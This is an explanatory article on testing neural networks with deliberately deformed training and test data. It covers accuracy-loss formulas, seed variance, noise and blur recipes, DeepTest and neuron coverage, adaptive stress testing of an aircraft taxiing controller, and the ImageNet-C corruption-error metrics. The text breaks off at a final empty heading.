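# Testing neural networks with deliberately deformed data, in training and at run time

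## The two places where data can be deformed

A deformation test measures how well a machine-learning system tolerates damage to its data. The tester deliberately changes the data by a known amount and compares the results with those the same system gives on undamaged data. With a neural network, the tester can deform either the examples it learns from or the new inputs it receives in use. The practice comes from ordinary software testing, where engineers have long used fault injection (planting errors in a system to see whether it recovers) and robustness testing (giving a program invalid or unexpected inputs and watching for failures). Deforming training data has no direct counterpart there, because ordinary programs do not learn from examples.

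A small experiment from the German Aerospace Center illustrates most of the terms. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues, 2026) used CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten categories such as planes, cats, frogs and ships. Each photograph has a label, the name of its category. The network learned from 45,000 photographs, the training set, and the researchers used another 5,000 to choose the best version of the network. The remaining 10,000 formed the test set, which played no part in the learning.

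During training, a program passes the training photographs through the network, compares each output with the label, and adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, to shrink the error. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch, and this experiment ran for 100 of them. The weights then stay fixed. Run time is the period when people use the trained model. Its accuracy is the share of test photographs it labels correctly, here about 93%.

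The learning algorithm is the whole procedure that turns a training set into a trained model. It includes the program code, settings such as the number of epochs, and the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices made during training.

### Two losses of accuracy

Write A for the learning algorithm, D for the training set and X for the test set. A(D) is then the trained model, and Acc(A(D), X) is its accuracy on the test set. When neither D nor X has suffered any deliberate damage, this accuracy is the clean baseline. A deformation T has a severity s, the number that sets its strength, so TₛX is the test set after the deformation and TₛD is the training set after it. Two subtractions follow:

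Run-time loss = Acc(A(D), X) − Acc(A(D), TₛX)

Training loss of accuracy = Acc(A(D), X) − Acc(A(TₛD), X)

"Loss" in both names means lost accuracy. It has nothing to do with the loss function, the error score that training drives down.

The run-time loss subtracts one term from another, and both use the same trained model, A(D). There is no retraining, so any difference comes from the inputs, and the result describes that one model. A tester can measure this loss without access to the training data or training code.

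The training loss of accuracy compares two networks on the same test set, one trained on clean data and the other on damaged data. The networks share only their training procedure, which is what the test examines. *Evaluating the classifier behavior with noisy data considering performance and robustness* (Sáez, Luengo and Herrera, 2015) defines robustness in this sense, as the capability of an algorithm to build models that corrupted data affect little. A more robust algorithm builds more similar models from clean and noisy data.

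Sáez and colleagues also discuss a relative version of the training measure, which divides the lost accuracy by the clean accuracy, and they point out that it can favor a poor classifier. A classifier that guesses at random between two equally common categories scores 50% whether its training data is clean or ruined, so its loss is zero and it appears perfectly robust. A good classifier that falls from 95% to 90% has a relative loss of about 0.05 and so ranks below the guesser. They propose dividing the error after training on deformed data by the clean accuracy instead, with lower scores being better. This gives (100 − 90)/95, or about 0.11, for the good classifier and (100 − 50)/50 = 1 for the guesser. The same problem arises at run time, and simply subtracting one accuracy from the other does not avoid it, so a loss figure is hard to interpret without the clean accuracy.

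### Four combinations of training and testing

The training data and the test data can each be clean or deformed, which gives four accuracies to measure. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Accuracy (invented numbers) | Clean test set | Deformed test set |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training set | 94% | 61% |
| Deformed training set | 90% | 87% |

The top-left cell is the clean baseline. The top-right cell shows the same trained model's accuracy on damaged inputs, so damage at run time lowers accuracy by 94 − 61 = 33 points. The bottom-left cell shows the accuracy of a new model trained on damaged data and tested on clean data, so damage in training lowers accuracy by 94 − 90 = 4 points.

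Neither formula uses the bottom-right cell, which gives the accuracy on damaged test data of the model trained on damaged data. This accuracy is 26 points higher than the ordinary model's, in the cell above, because the model saw damaged inputs during training. A tester who deformed both the training and test data and compared only 94% with 87% would report a loss of 7 points and miss the ordinary model's 33-point drop.

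Real experiments show the same pattern, sometimes more strongly. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues tested salt-and-pepper noise, among other deformations. This noise sets randomly chosen pixels to the minimum or maximum brightness. At the strongest reported setting, which affected a fifth of the pixels, the accuracy of the network trained on clean photographs fell from about 93% to about 25%, a run-time loss of nearly 70 points. When the researchers put the same noise into 10 to 20% of the training photographs, accuracy on fully noisy test photographs rose to about 91%. Accuracy on clean photographs fell only to about 91%, so the training loss of accuracy was around 2 points.

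Severity in a training test can involve both how badly the tester damages each affected example and what share of the examples they damage, as it did there. At run time, Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues damaged every test photograph.

The two-by-two table can be extended to a grid with many levels of noise. Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, trained networks on images of handwritten digits at 21 levels of noise and tested them at 81 levels, with 20 repeats for each training level. The noise level is the probability that a random shade of grey replaces any given pixel. For any given level of test noise, accuracy peaked when the training noise was at about the same level. But whatever the level of training noise, the resulting network did best on clean test digits.

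Experimenters also mean different things by a deformed training set. For some experiments, Tahmassebpur and colleagues damaged each image once and reused that copy in all 20 epochs. For the grid, they drew fresh noise every time the program loaded an image. If the noise replaces 80% of pixels, a given pixel has a 20% chance of surviving in a single fixed copy, but about a 99% chance (1 − 0.8²⁰) of surviving in at least one of 20 fresh copies. Fresh noise therefore leaves far more for the network to learn from at the same nominal severity, so two training losses are comparable only if both experiments used fixed copies or both used fresh noise.

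### Why one retraining is not enough

Training involves chance, which complicates the training test but not the run-time test of a single network. The program sets the starting weights at random, shuffles the examples, and often crops or flips images at random. Two runs on identical clean data therefore produce different networks, usually with different accuracies.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, for 64 epochs each time, changing only the seed. Average accuracy was 94.42%, the standard deviation was 0.15 points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. Picard (2021), in *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, ran 500 seeds on the same dataset and found that scores around 90.5% were as common as scores around 91.0%. The seed alone can therefore explain a half-point difference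 between two runs.

If a tester trains once on clean data and once on deformed data and finds a drop of half a point, the drop may be due to chance alone. Averaging over more runs reduces this uncertainty. If single runs have standard deviation σ, and the tester averages n clean runs and n deformed runs, the standard error of the difference is σ√(2/n). With Jordan's σ of 0.15 points, that is about 0.21 points for one run of each kind and 0.07 for ten. A single pair of runs would be enough to detect a drop of 4 points, but detecting a drop of 0.2 points would take many more. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues repeated every setting ten times for this reason.

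The formula assumes that results vary by the same amount across clean runs as across deformed runs, but this is not always true. In the digit experiments, the variation was largest at an intermediate level of training noise. Short training also increases the variation. With only 4 epochs, Jordan's standard deviation rose to 0.56 points and the gap between the best and worst runs rose to 6.6 points.

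Using the same seed for the clean run and the deformed run probably won't cancel out the random variation between them. Jordan repeated an earlier experiment by other researchers in which changing one bit in the starting weights was enough to produce the full amount of disagreement between runs, although he found that the effect depends on how long training lasts. Deformed training data disturb the process far more than changing one bit does.

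After full-length training, most of the spread between seeds came from the limited size of the test set, so it is less worrying than it looks. Jordan split the test set into two halves and checked whether seeds that did well on one half also did well on the other. The top quarter of runs on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points. He estimated that the networks' true accuracy, on an unlimited supply of similar photographs, had a standard deviation of 0.033 points across seeds.

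This reassurance fails when the test data differ from the training data, as they do after a run-time deformation. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. Their estimated true accuracy varied by 0.034 points on ordinary test photographs but by 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of objects.

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a more extreme case. An input is certified as robust if a mathematical proof guarantees that no small change to it, within a stated limit, will alter the model's answer. Across ten seeds, certified robustness had a standard deviation of 28.8%, compared with 0.1% for the ordinary accuracy of ImageNet networks in Picard's experiments. The two figures measure different properties, so their ratio should not be taken too literally. Still, a run-time test of one network is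 evidence about that network, and a claim about its architecture or training method requires testing several networks trained the same way from different seeds.

### Damaged labels, damaged inputs and natural change

A training example has two parts, an input and a label, and the tester can damage either. Label noise is a wrong label on an intact input, such as "dog" on a clear photograph of a cat. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, lists human error, ambiguity, faulty annotation pipelines and sensor failures among its everyday causes. Attribute noise is damage to the input while the label stays correct, such as a blurred photograph of a cat still labeled "cat", or a patient record with a missing blood-pressure reading. Sáez and colleagues distinguish both from outliers, which are unusual but correct examples, such as a hairless cat labeled "cat".

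Diochnos also distinguishes noise from poisoning, in which an attacker deliberately manipulates the training data. A deformation tester acts deliberately too, but usually imitates noise by choosing which examples to damage at random rather than selecting those that would do the most harm.

At run time, only the inputs can be deformed, because a trained model in use receives no labels. The test set does have labels, but they are used to score the model's answers, so scrambling them would make the score unreliable. Diochnos calls a model's error rate its risk when the labels are trustworthy and its disagreement rate when they may be faulty. To keep the score reliable, the deformation of an input also has to be label-preserving, meaning that the correct answer stays the same. If noise has removed every trace of a cat from a picture, for example, a wrong answer is not evidence of a weak model.

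Data also change without any tester. A difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use is called distribution shift. Write x for an input and y for its correct label. The joint distribution p(x, y) states how often each pairing of input and label occurs, and it factors in two ways, as p(x)p(y|x) and as p(y)p(x|y). The three main kinds of shift are changes in different factors:

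- In covariate shift the inputs change, p(x), while the relation between input and label, p(y|x), stays the same. A model that learned from daylight photographs of cats and dogs starts to receive photographs taken at night.
- Label shift is a change in how common each label is, p(y), while the inputs within each category, p(x|y), look as they did before. The share of dogs rises from half to nine-tenths.
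- In concept shift p(y|x) itself changes, so that the same input now has a different correct answer. An email provider widens its definition of spam, and messages that used to be acceptable no longer are.

A label-preserving deformation of the test inputs is roughly a deliberate covariate shift. Deleting most of the dog examples from the training set produces a label shift, and wrong training labels create a mismatch in p(y|x) between training and use. Run-time deformations of inputs cannot imitate concept shift because they keep the correct answer fixed by design, so a spam filter could pass every such test and still fail when the definition of spam changes.

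## How deformations are built and graded

Each deformation has a recipe, which determines what information the data lose, and a severity, which determines how much. Images, labels, text and whole records need different recipes.

### Noise and blur in images

Write x for the brightness of one pixel, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and x̃ for its brightness after the deformation. Tahmassebpur and colleagues define two kinds of noise:

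Additive noise: x̃ = (1 − p)x + pξ

Replacement noise: x̃ = (1 − b)x + bu, where b is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0

Here ξ and u are random numbers drawn anew for each pixel. In both formulas, p = 0 leaves the image clean and p = 1 turns it into pure noise. In between, additive noise fades the whole image and adds a random pattern, so no pixel keeps its exact value. Replacement noise overwrites a fraction p of the pixels, without marking which ones, and leaves the rest unchanged.

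With both kinds of noise, the mean of a pixel over many noisy images is (1 − p) times its clean mean plus a constant, so averaging all the noisy 3s in a training set gives a faint but undistorted picture of the average 3. Tahmassebpur and colleagues showed mathematically that when the noise is heavy, very wide networks in effect compare a new image with the average of each category and pick the closest. At p = 0.75, a person can hardly recognize the training digits, yet networks trained on them labeled 80 to 90% of clean digits correctly.

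A simple way to blur an image is to replace each block of k × k pixels with its average, then stretch the smaller image back to full size. With k = 4, sixteen numbers become one. Edges and textures disappear, while broad areas of light and dark remain. Averaging many blurred copies doesn't bring the detail back, because the same detail is missing from every copy.

How much the loss of image detail matters depends on the task. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, shrank camera images from 200 × 360 color pixels to 8 × 16 grey ones, and their network could still steer a simulated aircraft along a taxiway. Rotations, shifts and smooth warps move pixels and mainly lose the parts of the image that leave the frame.

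### Labels, text and records

Label flips leave the inputs intact. A uniform flip at rate η among C categories keeps each label correct with probability 1 − η and changes it to any particular wrong category with probability η/(C − 1). The correct label remains the most common one for a given kind of input as long as η is below (C − 1)/C, which is 90% for ten categories. A flip can also follow a confusion pattern, in which wrong labels go to similar-looking categories, as human errors tend to. If every mislabeled cat is labeled a dog, "cat" stops being the most common label for cats at η = 50%. Some programs implement uniform flips by drawing the new label from all C categories, including the correct one, so a nominal rate of 50% among ten categories produces only 45% wrong labels.

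Extreme damage to an input can have much the same effect as a wrong label. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018) compared the two by giving a random 20% of the CIFAR-10 training photographs either wrong labels or pixel noise with ten times the standard deviation of the data. It counted how often the network learned an example and later misclassified it. The distribution of these counts looked similar in both cases.

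Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The usual text deformation replaces each token with a random one with probability p. This preserves the length of the text and the position of every remaining token. A token's number cannot be adjusted slightly the way a pixel's brightness can, because tokens with neighboring numbers need not have related meanings. A ten-token sentence stays unchanged with probability (1 − p)¹⁰, or about 35% at p = 0.1, so even a low rate alters most sentences of that length or longer.

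Other recipes delete, duplicate or reorder whole records without changing their contents. Deleting records at random shrinks the training set but roughly preserves its proportions, whereas deleting records from only one category shifts them. Duplicating a record adds no information but gives it more weight in training. Reordering has no effect if the training program shuffles the data, but it destroys information when the order has meaning, as in video or a patient's history. Testers also use these recipes to plant faults in training data.

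### Whether the correct answer survives

Run-time deformations must preserve the correct label, but this condition is easy to break. A handwritten 6 rotated by 180 degrees becomes a 9, so a network that answers "9" is right, but the test counts an error because it keeps the original label. Blurring or shrinking an image can also remove the information needed to label it. If the tester shrinks an image by a factor of eight, the color of a traffic light three pixels wide largely disappears into its surroundings, while a truck in the same image is still obvious. A severity that is safe for one object may therefore be too high for another.

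In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) distinguish validity from label preservation. They call an input valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the system's domain. A photograph of a car is not a valid input for an animal classifier, even though the classifier will label it as an animal. An upside-down 6 is valid, but its correct label is now 9. Riccio and Tonella examined images from five test generators with two automated validators and 220 human assessors. The validators accepted 84% of the images and matched human judgment 78% of the time, but the images did not always keep their expected labels. These validators learn to reconstruct ordinary training images and reject any image they reconstruct badly, so they can accept a 6 that has become a clear 9.

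For this reason, *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) relied on people to judge the images that the tested networks misclassified. The study recruited 364 participants, and two of them judged each image. For the digit and small-photograph datasets, participants chose one of ten categories or marked the image as invalid.

Retraining a network on deformed data is another way to check whether the deformation preserved the correct answers. High accuracy after retraining is good evidence that it did, but low accuracy may have other causes. In *Testing Deep Learning Models*, Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker (2022) tested a network that scored 99.26% on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. With rotation set to 30, 60 and 90 degrees for the test digits, accuracy fell to 96.23%, 74.99% and 57.04%. When the training digits were rotated too, accuracy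 at the 90-degree setting was 98.45%, so nearly all the digits were still identifiable and the original model was at fault. With shifts set to half the image's width and height, accuracy was 17%, and training on shifted digits raised it only to 86.82%. Some of those digits had probably slid out of the frame.

Testers often have no reliable label for a deformed input. They can then use a metamorphic relation, a rule for how the output should respond to a known change in the input. In the simplest case, the model f should give the same answer before and after the deformation T, so f(Tx) = f(x). Ahuja and colleagues also describe relations in which the answer should change. If a tester mirrors a street photograph, an object detector's boxes around cars should move to the mirrored positions. If the tester adds an object without covering any others, the object count should rise.

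When a valid relation fails, at least one of the two answers is wrong, but you can't tell which from the test alone. A model can also pass by making the same mistake twice. The relation can also be wrong for some inputs. For example, mirroring a photograph usually preserves its label, but it turns a "left turn only" sign into a "right turn only" sign.

### Rain, fog and blur on driving networks

*DeepTest* (Tian, Pei and colleagues, 2018) applied metamorphic relations to three neural networks from a self-driving competition held by Udacity, an online education company. The networks, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, had placed second, third and sixth. Each turns camera images into a steering angle between −25 and +25 degrees, which the researchers rescaled to between −1 and 1.

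The researchers changed brightness by adding a constant to every pixel and contrast by multiplying every pixel by a constant. They also shifted, enlarged, sheared, rotated and blurred the images, and they used Photoshop filters to add rain and fog. A car should steer in nearly the same way after most of these changes, but small differences in steering are harmless, so the relation needs some tolerance:

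(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ × MSE

Here θ̂ is the human label for the original image, θₜ is the network's steering angle for the deformed image, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images. The tester chooses λ, and Tian and colleagues mostly reported results for λ = 5. Chauffeur's MSE was 0.06. If that figure is in the rescaled units, the rule with λ = 5 allows an error of up to √0.3, about 0.55 or nearly 14 degrees. Any violation would then be a large steering error, provided the original angle is still correct for the deformed image.

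That condition fails for large rotations. Tian and colleagues therefore counted violations from a simple transformation only at settings where the average error stayed within 0.03 of the error on the original images. This filter removes settings at which the correct steering angle has changed, but it also removes settings at which the original angle is still correct and the network fails on most images, because both raise the average error.

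With these thresholds, DeepTest found 6,339 erroneous behaviors: 4,448 in fog, 741 in rain, 330 under simple transformations and 820 in a guided search that combined transformations. The weaknesses differed between networks. Rambo accounted for 4,112 of the fog cases and Chauffeur for 650 of the rain cases. The researchers inspected the reported cases and judged 130 to be false alarms. The totals depend heavily on the tolerance λ. For simple transformations, the count fell from 23,391 at λ = 1 to 3 at λ = 10.

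After the researchers retrained Epoch with some of the deformed images, its error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 on other foggy images and from 0.13 to 0.07 on rainy ones. Its error on ordinary images also fell slightly.

### Neuron coverage as a guide

The guided search relied on neuron coverage, a measure from *DeepXplore* (2017). Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons, its small computing units, whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. Software testers often track code coverage, the share of a program's code that their tests have run, but this reveals little about a neural network because it runs much the same code whatever the input.

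DeepTest's search takes an image, picks two transformations with random settings, and applies both. If the new image activates neurons that no earlier image did, the program keeps it, gives those two transformations priority in later attempts, and uses the new image as another starting point. After a set number of failed attempts, it moves on to another starting image. Starting from 100 images that activated 46% of the neurons in one part of Chauffeur, the search reached 88% with 254 new images. Applying the transformations one at a time reached 75% with 7,000 new images.

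Higher coverage is only useful if it helps to find errors, and Tian and colleagues did not test whether the guided search found more errors than an equally large random choice of combinations. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that earlier coverage-based tests had probably found faults because their searches aimed at wrong answers, so high coverage may have contributed little.

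Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested the idea on eight networks, including two for driving. They modified two standard attack algorithms, which look for small input changes that cause errors, to also activate more neurons, and generated 2,095 sets of test images. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with the success of the attacks in only 2 of 64 results, and a negative correlation in 33. Higher coverage also tended to go with less natural images. They warned against making coverage the goal of test generation, but did not conclude that it is useless.

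Newer measures also have problems. Neural Coverage, a 2023 measure, rises with the variance of the neurons' outputs, so extra tests can reduce the supposed coverage. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that two tests with outputs of +10 and −10 have a variance of 100, but adding two more with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. The measure's designers dealt with this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the order could lower the score by up to 10.42%.

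*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) raises a more basic objection, that high coverage might just mean that the test set shares the training set's biases. Research on coverage continues, and *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) extends it to language models. Of DeepTest's 6,339 finds, 5,189 came from plain rain and fog, so most do not depend on whether coverage is a useful measure.

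### Setting the severity

The most direct way to state severity is in the units of the recipe, such as degrees of rotation or the standard deviation of the noise. Other testers can reproduce such a setting exactly, but the numbers for two deformations may have nothing in common. *ConwayNet* (2026), which tests a new design of image network, illustrates this with three kinds of noise from ImageNet-C, a widely used set of image deformations:

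- Gaussian noise adds a random number with standard deviation c to each pixel.
- Shot noise imitates a camera that catches few photons. It draws a random count whose average is cx and divides it by c.
- Impulse noise, another name for salt-and-pepper noise, turns a pixel black with probability c/2 and white with probability c/2.

Any result below 0 then becomes 0, and any result above 1 becomes 1. *ConwayNet* uses nine levels of each type of noise. The last two columns of this table, calculated from the formulas, give the typical (root-mean-square) change in a pixel's brightness.

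| Noise | c at level 1 | c at level 5 | c at level 9 | Change to a mid-grey pixel, level 5 | Change to a black pixel, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.08 | 0.38 | 1.20 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Shot | 60 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Impulse | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

A larger c means stronger Gaussian or impulse noise but weaker shot noise. The level numbers aren't comparable across noise types either. Of the three noises at level 5, shot noise changes a mid-grey pixel the most and a black pixel not at all, while impulse noise changes the grey pixel the least and the black one the most. Their order of strength depends on how dark the pictures are. A network that loses 10 points of accuracy at level 5 of one noise and 20 points at level 5 of another doesn't necessarily handle the second kind worse, because the second test may have been harder.

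Severity can instead be measured as a distance between the deformed image and the original, such as the mean squared difference between their pixels. This puts all deformations on one scale, but it poorly reflects how noticeable they are to people. Moving a finely striped image sideways by one pixel changes many pixels greatly, but a viewer would barely notice.

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, wanted a scale closer to human vision. They started from visual information fidelity (VIF), an existing measure of image quality that equals 1 for a perfect copy and falls toward 0 as the image degrades. Their measure of visual change is

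Δᵥ = 1 − VIF

with Δᵥ set to 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image. This takes account of the starting image. Brightening a dark photograph can make a car easier to recognize, for example, while the same brightening of a pale photograph can hide it.

Hu and colleagues then estimated how much visual change people tolerate from about 2,000 people's attempts to recognize cars in images with eight kinds of deformation. For artificial frost, the limit was 0.84 for recognizing the car correctly and 0.91 for giving the same answer as before. A vision system meets the requirements if it stays accurate and consistent up to those limits. This is a sensible standard for a machine that takes over a human task such as driving, but networks can learn from images deformed beyond what people tolerate, as the nearly unrecognizable training digits showed.

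Testers can also grade severity by the errors of a reference model. They either pick settings at which that model loses the same amount of accuracy under every deformation, or divide the tested model's errors by the reference model's. The scale then depends on which reference model they choose. For example, the strongest salt-and-pepper noise in the experiment by Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues would count as severe if the reference were their network trained on clean photographs, but as mild if it were the one trained with that noise.

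### Sampling, sweeping and searching

After choosing the deformations, the tester must decide which settings to try. Random sampling can estimate how often a model fails if the samples match the conditions of interest, but it is weak on rare failures. If n independent random tests produce no failure, the tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, or 0.3% after 1,000 tests.

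Testing a grid of fixed severity levels shows where performance starts to break down, but the number of tests grows quickly when deformations are combined. DeepTest used ten settings for each of seven simple transformations, producing 70 new images per original. Applying all seven at once would allow ten million combinations.

A search uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next one, so it can find failures that sampling and grids would miss. However, the number of failures it finds cannot be used to estimate how often they occur in normal use.

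Adaptive stress testing searches for failures that build up over many steps. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest total reward. Here the program learns to make an existing controller fail, and it earns more reward for likely failures than for far-fetched ones.

Julian and colleagues applied it to their taxiing aircraft in X-Plane 11, a realistic flight simulator. The aircraft moved at 5 meters per second, and once per second a network converted the shrunken camera image into a rudder command. The test works as follows:

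1. The state is the current condition of the simulation, including the aircraft's position and heading.
2. The action is a disturbance of the camera image. Choosing a separate change for each of the 128 pixels would give far too many options, so the search chooses one number, δ. A verification tool called Marabou then looks for the image change that pushes the rudder command furthest in one direction while altering no pixel by more than the size of δ. The sign of δ sets the direction.
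3. The simulator advances one step with the disturbed image. The run counts as a failure if the aircraft is more than 10 meters from the center of the taxiway, and it ends without one if the aircraft gets more than 200 meters along.
4. Each ordinary step earns log p(a), where p(a) is the assumed likelihood of the disturbance and is higher for small ones. Reaching a failure earns 0. Ending without a failure brings a large penalty that grows with the distance from failure.
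5. The search repeats this many times and spends more of its attempts on the sequences that have earned the most.

The reward uses logarithms because adding them is equivalent to multiplying likelihoods. If the disturbances at different steps are independent, the failure with the highest total reward is therefore the one with the most likely sequence of disturbances. The large penalty makes the search find some failure before it looks for a more likely one.

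In ordinary testing, over 400 simulations with random starting positions and four kinds of cloud cover, the controller had brought the aircraft to within 0.3 meters of the taxiway's center on average after 20 seconds. When the search could choose only between the two strongest disturbances, one in each direction, it found no failure with pixel changes of up to 0.027, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0.028 it found disturbances that drove the aircraft off the taxiway in 26 steps, and at 0.040 in 11.

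With a limit of 0.035, always pushing in the same direction was not enough, but the search found image changes that could turn the aircraft right and then sharply left. For comparison, instead of using Marabou, the researchers tried 5,000 random image changes at each step and applied the most disruptive one. At the same limit, the aircraft never strayed more than 5 meters from the center.

This comparison also raises a doubt about the word "likely". The formula for p(a) depends only on the size of the disturbance, so it gives Marabou's carefully chosen pattern the same likelihood as any other pattern of that size, even though random noise would almost never produce that pattern. Julian and colleagues also assumed the bell curve behind p(a) rather than fitting it to disturbances from real cameras. The result is better evidence of a weakness in the controller than of how often it would fail.

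The search helped explain the weakness. In the failure it found, the aircraft crossed the centerline in a gap between the painted dashes, where the disturbances had their greatest effect. Julian and colleagues then replayed the same strategy from different starting points along the taxiway. The aircraft reached the edge when it crossed between dashes, but otherwise stayed on the taxiway.

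## Image models on deformed inputs

The standard procedure for testing image classifiers at run time comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took the validation photographs of ImageNet, which show objects from 1,000 categories and play no part in training, and deformed each one in 15 ways at five severities. The result, ImageNet-C, amounts to 75 damaged copies of one test set. The deformations fall into four groups:

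- Noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise.
- Blur: an unfocused lens, frosted glass, a moving camera, and zooming in quickly.
- Weather: snow, frost on the lens, fog and changes in brightness.
- Digital: changed contrast, local stretching, visible pixels and JPEG compression.

Every tester uses the same files, so nobody can pick the deformations that suit a particular model, and scores from different laboratories are comparable. The deformations still vary somewhat within a level. For example, each image gets its own fog pattern.

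The rules discourage training on the 15 deformations because the benchmark is meant to measure how a network copes with deformations it has not seen. Researchers who train on them anyway should say so clearly. In the experiment by Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues, for example, training with salt-and-pepper noise removed nearly all of the accuracy loss that this noise had caused. Earlier studies had also found that training on one kind of blur does not carry over to other kinds. Researchers may still crop and mirror their training images or add other distortions, such as uniform noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra deformations, one for each group, that researchers can use to tune their methods.

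### The corruption error

A model's raw error rates are hard to combine, because fog hides an object more than a change in brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide each model's errors by those of AlexNet, an influential image network from 2012. Write E(f, c, s) for the share of photographs that model f labels wrongly under deformation c at severity s. The corruption error is

CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, c, s) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, c, s)

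with both sums running over the five severities. Averaging the 15 corruption errors gives the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

A model with few errors on clean photographs will usually have fewer errors on damaged ones too, even if the damage costs it just as much accuracy. The relative version therefore subtracts the clean error at every severity:

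Relative CE(f, c) = Σₛ [E(f, c, s) − E(f, clean)] / Σₛ [E(AlexNet, c, s) − E(AlexNet, clean)]

This table works through one deformation with invented numbers.

| Error rate (invented) | Clean | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 | Sum of 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 350 |
| New model | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 250 |

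Both models lose 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 points of accuracy at the five severities, so the new model's relative corruption error is 150/150, or 100%. Its corruption error is lower, at 250/350, or 71%, because it is more accurate than AlexNet on undeformed images, not because it is more robust. If the other 14 deformations gave the same result, the mCE would fall to 71% even though the new model loses as much accuracy as AlexNet.

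Dividing by AlexNet's errors also determines how much each deformation counts in the average. AlexNet's average error was 92.3% under impulse noise but 56.5% under changed brightness. One extra point of error therefore adds 1.1 points to the corruption error for impulse noise and 1.8 points for brightness. In the relative version, it adds 2.0 points for impulse noise and 7.7 for brightness, so a few mild deformations can dominate the average.

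### From AlexNet to ResNet

Hendrycks and Dietterich used these measures to test whether years of progress in classifying clean photographs had also made networks more robust. The table gives some of their results. VGG, ResNet and ResNeXt are successors of AlexNet, and a higher number in a name means a deeper network.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
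| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5% | 123.3% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9% | 122.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7% | 103.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

The mean corruption error (mCE) fell by almost a quarter from AlexNet to ResNet-50, while the relative mCE rose slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness had "barely changed" and that the lower mCE mostly reflected better accuracy on clean photographs.

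The scores are easier to judge when converted back into accuracy. Averaged over all deformations and severities, AlexNet's accuracy fell from 56.5% to about 21%, and ResNet-50's fell from 76.1% to about 39%. These losses of about 35 and 37 points support the conclusion. However, AlexNet started with less accuracy and kept about 37% of it, while ResNet-50 kept about 51%. A tester who compared these percentages instead of the point losses would call ResNet-50 clearly more robust.

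The ResNeXt networks did better on both measures, as did larger networks in general. Some plausible remedies failed. For example, removing noise from the images first raised ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 82.1%, probably because it also removed fine detail from images that had no noise. But adding training photographs repainted in various artistic styles lowered the mCE from 76.7% to 69.3%. These scores date from 2019 and describe networks designed in the years after AlexNet, so they don't show how current classifiers perform.

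### Flips between nearly identical images

A classifier can also be unstable under changes too small to count as damage. To measure this, Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-P, which turns each validation photograph into ten kinds of short sequence, each with more than 30 frames. In one kind the picture slides sideways by one pixel per frame, and in others it slowly rotates, tilts, brightens or changes size.

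The flip probability is the share of neighboring frame pairs on which the model's answer changes. If its answers to five frames are dog, dog, wolf, dog, dog, the answer flips in two of four steps, so the flip probability is 50%. In noise sequences, each frame has fresh noise and does not continue the previous one, so the tester compares each later frame with the first, which is the clean photograph. The same five answers would then count as one flip in four. Dividing a model's flip probability by AlexNet's gives the flip rate, and averaging this over the ten kinds of sequence gives the mean flip rate.

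In sequences where the picture gradually changes size, ResNet-18 changed its answer at 15.6% of the steps, or nearly five times in 30 steps, although the object stays plainly visible. AlexNet changed its answer at 23.5% of the steps, so ResNet-18's flip rate, measured relative to AlexNet's, is 66%.

Like other metamorphic relations, checking that a model's prediction stays the same when an image is deformed needs no labels, but a model can pass with consistently wrong answers. A model can also be more stable than another but less accurate on damaged images. VGG-19 had a higher mean corruption error than ResNet-18 (88.9% against 84.7%) but a lower mean flip rate (66.9% against 72.8%).

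### Smooth warps and relative stability

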